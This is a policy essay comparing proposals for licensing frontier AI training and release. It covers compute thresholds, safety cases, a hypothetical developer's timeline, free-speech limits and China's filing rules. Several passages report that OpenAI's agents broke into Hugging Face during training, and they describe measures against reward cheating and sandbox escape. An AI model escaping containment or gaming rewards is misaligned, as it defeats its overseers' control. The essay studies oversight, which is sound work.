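Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, proposed licensing three stages. In his example, Microsoft could need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI could need one to train a model there and another to deploy it. He also described a simpler system with only a deployment licence, which the regulator would refuse if the developer had trained the model unsafely. Developers would not have to apply before training, but a refusal would come too late if someone had already stolen the model.

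ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a campaign group, also has three licences but divides them differently.

| Proposal | Computing threshold | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | 10²⁶ operations | Authorisation for each run | Certification of each model |
| Smith | Not fixed | Licences for the data centre and for training | Licence to deploy |
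| ControlAI | 10²⁵ operations for training; 10¹⁷ per second for data centres | Licences for training and for computing power | Licence to build applications on the model |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation* | 10²⁶ operations | Notice, then a risk assessment, later perhaps approval | Possible approval based on independent tests |

ControlAI's limit for data centres, 10¹⁷ operations per second, is very low. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take more than three years. The American reporting rule in force when Salvador wrote applied to clusters a thousand times faster. A low limit makes it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by splitting a run among many small sites, but it would also require many operators with no connection to frontier AI to track their hardware and check their customers' identities.

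The application licence is only a partial second gate. It covers products that other developers build on a licensed model, and approval is automatic unless the product makes the model significantly more capable.

ControlAI would also ban some systems, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves other AI. OpenAI says AI already speeds up parts of its work on new models, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). The ban on AI that improves other AI would therefore prohibit something a leading developer already does.

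*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a more gradual route. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs and later submit risk assessments. In time they might need approval, as companies do for rocket launches. A developer that refused to take part would lose the right to accumulate the advanced chips it needs. The paper predicts little extra work because companies already assess risks when they plan a run this expensive. That is plausible for the paperwork, but security would probably take more work. The paper notes that in 2024 no developer met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

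### Safety cases for training

The risk assessment in that plan would take the form of a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to decisions about developing a system, including training it. The two kinds of case need different evidence because the developer can test the finished model before release, but has to argue before training that it can contain whatever the training produces.

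OpenAI took up the idea after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because models behave in more complex ways with each new level of ability.

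Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove tasks that reward a model for cheating and use partly trained versions of the model to look for ways out of its isolated environment. They should also store records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them, and have an alarm that automatically pauses a training run. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal use or release.

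Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model needs to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. The reviews come at sensible points, but OpenAI controls them. Its own safety advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

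Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to have six people inside the company for four months and to publish two reports. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praised the choice of assessors but argued that they had less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. The assessors' reports could show whether OpenAI's safety cases are accurate, while a licensing agency could also reject a weak safety case.

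On 9 September, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements that included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to carry out such evaluations. An evaluation is a gate only if a bad result can stop the release. Diario TI noted that OpenAI did not name a federal bill, and that Congress and regulators would still have to settle the capability thresholds and the assessors' powers.

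### One model through both gates

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, wants to train a model called Heron under Salvador's system in 2027. It has 100,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, for a total of 4 × 10¹⁹. At that rate, the original training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 87 days, and another 10²⁶ operations of reinforcement learning take about 29. *Certified Safe* sets no deadlines for the agency, so this example uses assumed times of 30 days for the first review and 45 for the second.

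| Date in 2027 | What happens | Main document | What the board can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Larkfield reports a planned total of 4 × 10²⁶ operations | Compute report | The size of the project |
| 18 January | It applies to train Heron | Training application | Design, data, security, containment and forecasts |
| 17 February | The board approves | Training authorisation | The same, plus what inspectors found |
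| 1 March to 27 May | Original training run | Checkpoint results | An unfinished model |
| 1 to 30 June | Reinforcement learning | Certification basis and test plan | New abilities as they appear |
| 1 July to 14 August | Larkfield and the agency test Heron | Test results and safety arguments | The finished model |
| 15 August | Larkfield releases Heron | Deployment card | Use by the public, from then on |

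In January and February, the board can send inspectors to try to break into Larkfield's data centre, and have its own engineers run one of Larkfield's older models in the training environment to see whether it escapes. It can also check whether the company's past forecasts were accurate. The board can learn a lot from these checks about the risk of theft and of incidents like the one involving Hugging Face.

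The board can't measure what Heron will be able to do. Developers can predict a model's average performance fairly well from the computation and data they plan to use, but *Certified Safe* warns that these predictions may not reveal a new ability before it emerges. Suppose Larkfield forecasts that Heron will solve 10–15% of a set of hacking tasks by the end of March, and it solves 12%. The forecast for mid-June is 30–40%, but after two weeks of reinforcement learning Heron solves 65%, a result that no document from January could have contained.

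Under Salvador's plan, the board sees the result in June and can pause the run or demand stronger security. An agency that could act only at the two licensing gates would find out in July, after Larkfield's staff had spent weeks working with a model that was much better at hacking than anyone had approved. The checks during training are therefore at least as important as either licence.

### Where "before training" lies

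*Certified Safe* treated training as one long event, putting the original run and everything after it, including reinforcement learning, under the same authorisation. This was reasonable in 2024, when the original run used the vast majority of the computation, but developers now repeatedly put models through further reinforcement learning.

Suppose Larkfield spends another 2 × 10²⁵ operations on Heron in October. This round alone is far below the threshold, but it raises Heron's total, which was already above the threshold, to 4.2 × 10²⁶. The agency can't tell from the number of operations whether October's training made Heron more polite or better at hacking. Salvador proposes that the developer notify the agency of changes made to fix safety problems and repeat some tests, usually while the model stays on sale.

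OpenAI's guidelines call for the decision before each reinforcement learning run continues. This is closer to where the danger arises, but "run" would need a definition, because a company could divide a large run into ten small ones. A regulator could instead require a new approval whenever the added computation reached a set share of the total, or whenever a checkpoint scored outside its forecast range. The second rule follows the model's abilities more closely, but it works only for abilities that are tested.

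A regulator could also approve reinforcement learning in stages, much as drug trials move from small to large. OpenAI took a similar approach when it put its largest run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Small runs would not reveal every problem, but they would give reviewers evidence from the model itself.

However, no agency could approve every step. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's staff must pause a suspicious activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. A regulator can't convene a board that quickly, but it could approve the alarm system in advance, require the company to act on its alerts, and check the records afterwards. It is therefore important that nobody can alter those records.

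### Computation as a trigger

Regulators favour computation thresholds because a developer can estimate computation before training starts, and a very large run is hard to hide. But computation becomes a weaker indicator of danger as training methods improve. *Certified Safe* notes that Mistral-7B, a small model from late 2023, outperformed the best model of 2021, which was 40 times larger. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth as many, or about 1.25 × 10²⁵.

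A fixed threshold would then miss some dangerous models. Lowering it would catch more of them, but reviewers would also have to spend time on many harmless models. Raising it to cover only the largest training runs, as some proposals suggest, would keep the workload small but let through cheaper models with abilities that had worried regulators a few years earlier.

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants "capability-based" rules instead, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This makes sense for a release licence, but a licence to train would still have to rely on computation, spending or the company's forecasts. The most workable combination is probably to use a computation threshold to decide which companies to inspect and capability tests to decide what they may release.

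### Delay, unknown standards and large companies

The second gate would cause more delay than the first, because Larkfield could prepare for the first while it was still designing Heron. The second comes when the model is ready to earn money, and the 45 days in the example are almost as long as the median 49-day lead on Epoch AI's index. Salvador tries to shorten this delay by planning the tests during training and letting the agency check results as they arrive. Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator.

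An unclear standard can delay a release even more than a slow review. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, raised this objection in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, after the government had removed Anthropic's Fable 5 from the market and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. He argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission, so the government would always refuse. This prediction was too pessimistic, since the government cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks, but his complaint is a good reason to publish the requirements before requiring a licence. Salvador's certification basis would help only partly, because the developer and the agency would not finish it until training was nearly over and the developer had spent most of the money.

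Smith also warned that complicated rules could entrench a few powerful companies. *Certified Safe* considers this one of the easier problems, because the threshold exempts small developers. Diario TI reported that OpenAI also wants the rules to apply only to a small group of well-resourced developers, not to start-ups or researchers. Such exemptions answer the objection for companies that stay small, but not for one trying to build its first frontier model. That company would be applying for the first time, while its established rivals had already done so several times. It might also have to rent a licensed data centre from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, which sell AI services themselves. A regulator could reduce the established companies' advantage by certifying data centres independently and requiring their owners to rent to competitors on equal terms.

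### Foreign and open models

An American agency could restrict US sales of a model trained in China, as Thomas proposed, but it could not inspect the training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes extending the first gate abroad by letting only countries with an internationally certified licensing system import advanced chips. This depends on the exporting countries cooperating, and it would be less effective if other countries made good chips of their own or developers learned to train frontier models with fewer chips.

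For open models, the release decision is effectively the last one. *Certified Safe* says tests should use whatever methods will be available to users. If anyone will be able to download and retrain a model, the tests should include attempts to remove its safeguards by retraining it. The same weights could then pass as an online service and fail as a download. This reflects a real difference in what users can do, though supporters of open models may see it as discrimination.

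### Free speech

In the United States, a company could argue that requiring a licence to release a model amounts to requiring a licence to speak. The closest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project in the 1990s. The government classed such software as a weapon, so he needed an export licence to share it. A federal district court agreed with him that the program was speech.

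Mark and Scher explain that a later appeals decision distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, and that the case never produced a binding precedent. They infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They think a court that disagreed about the weights would probably still allow licensing with proper safeguards.

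Older cases give a clearer idea of what those safeguards might be. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films because it did not guarantee a quick decision and prompt review by a court. If judges applied the same standard to AI, an open-ended safety review would be vulnerable to a legal challenge. Mark and Scher add that Congress would need to pass a new law, which should state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

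They think the government would find it much harder to keep AI research secret. Courts presume that a ban on publishing is unconstitutional unless the publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A training licence avoids part of this problem, because a developer can show its methods to the regulator without giving up the right to publish them. A licence requirement before release is more open to legal challenge, especially for open models, because uploading weights for anyone to download looks more like publishing than running a paid service does.

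### Licensing the company

Another option is to license the developer instead of each model. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating companies that spend heavily on AI research, whatever the size of their models. The *FRONTIER Act* partly takes this approach, because its strictest duties depend on revenue and spending as well as on training a large model.

The case for licensing companies has grown stronger as reinforcement learning has become more important. A company's licence could cover every training run, experiment and internal use, including research models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. A regulator could also assess the company's security and monitoring once instead of for every model.

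A careful company can still produce a dangerous model. A company licence could also turn into a check on paperwork, as certification under Responsible Care did. And if the main penalty is closing one of the largest AI companies, a regulator will hesitate to use it over a problem with one model.

An AI regulator could combine the two approaches, as the FAA does with its production and type certificates. The developer would hold a continuing licence, and the regulator would review each important model separately before release. This would match the evidence available to reviewers at each stage, since Larkfield's January application contained mostly evidence about the company rather than the model.

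### China's two filings

China already requires AI companies to file with the government, and some people describe this as a licence. Neither of the two main filings comes before training.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, formally require companies to register certain services after launch. A company that launches a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, within ten working days. The filing describes the algorithm and includes the company's own safety assessment.

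The second comes from interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Companies must carry out a security assessment as well as file their algorithms if their public chatbots or similar services could influence opinion in the same way. The measures exempt research and internal use that does not provide a service to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a frontier model without filing anything under them.

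The second step works in practice as permission to launch, although the measures call it a filing. Provincial officials and then the national regulator examine the company's documents and test the model, and companies wait for the result before opening the service to everyone. Baidu and several others opened theirs at the end of August 2023, after the first approvals. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process, 238 of them that year. A service that uses an already approved model can usually register locally through a simpler process.

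The review covers training to some extent. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to check samples of their training data for illegal material. They should also have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, many of them on political content, discrimination and privacy, and their models should give acceptable answers to at least 90% of the questions sampled.

China's experience is good evidence that a government can review hundreds of AI services before release without halting the industry. It is much weaker evidence that a government can judge whether a model would help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control, because the tests were mostly designed to find forbidden answers.
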